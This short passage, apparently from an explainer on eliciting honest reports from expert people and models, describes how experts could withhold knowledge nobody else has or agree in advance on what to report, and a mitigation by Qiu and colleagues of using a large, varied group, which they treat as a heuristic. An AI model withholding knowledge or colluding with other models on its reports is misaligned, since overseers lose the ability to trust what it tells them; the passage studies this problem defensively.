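Experts could also withhold something that nobody else knows, since it doesn't help Carol predict the other experts. Or they could agree in advance on what to report. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group of people and models, so that no expert can be sure of being the only one who knows something and collusion becomes harder. They regard this as a heuristic, not a robust solution, and a varied group can still share a mistake.
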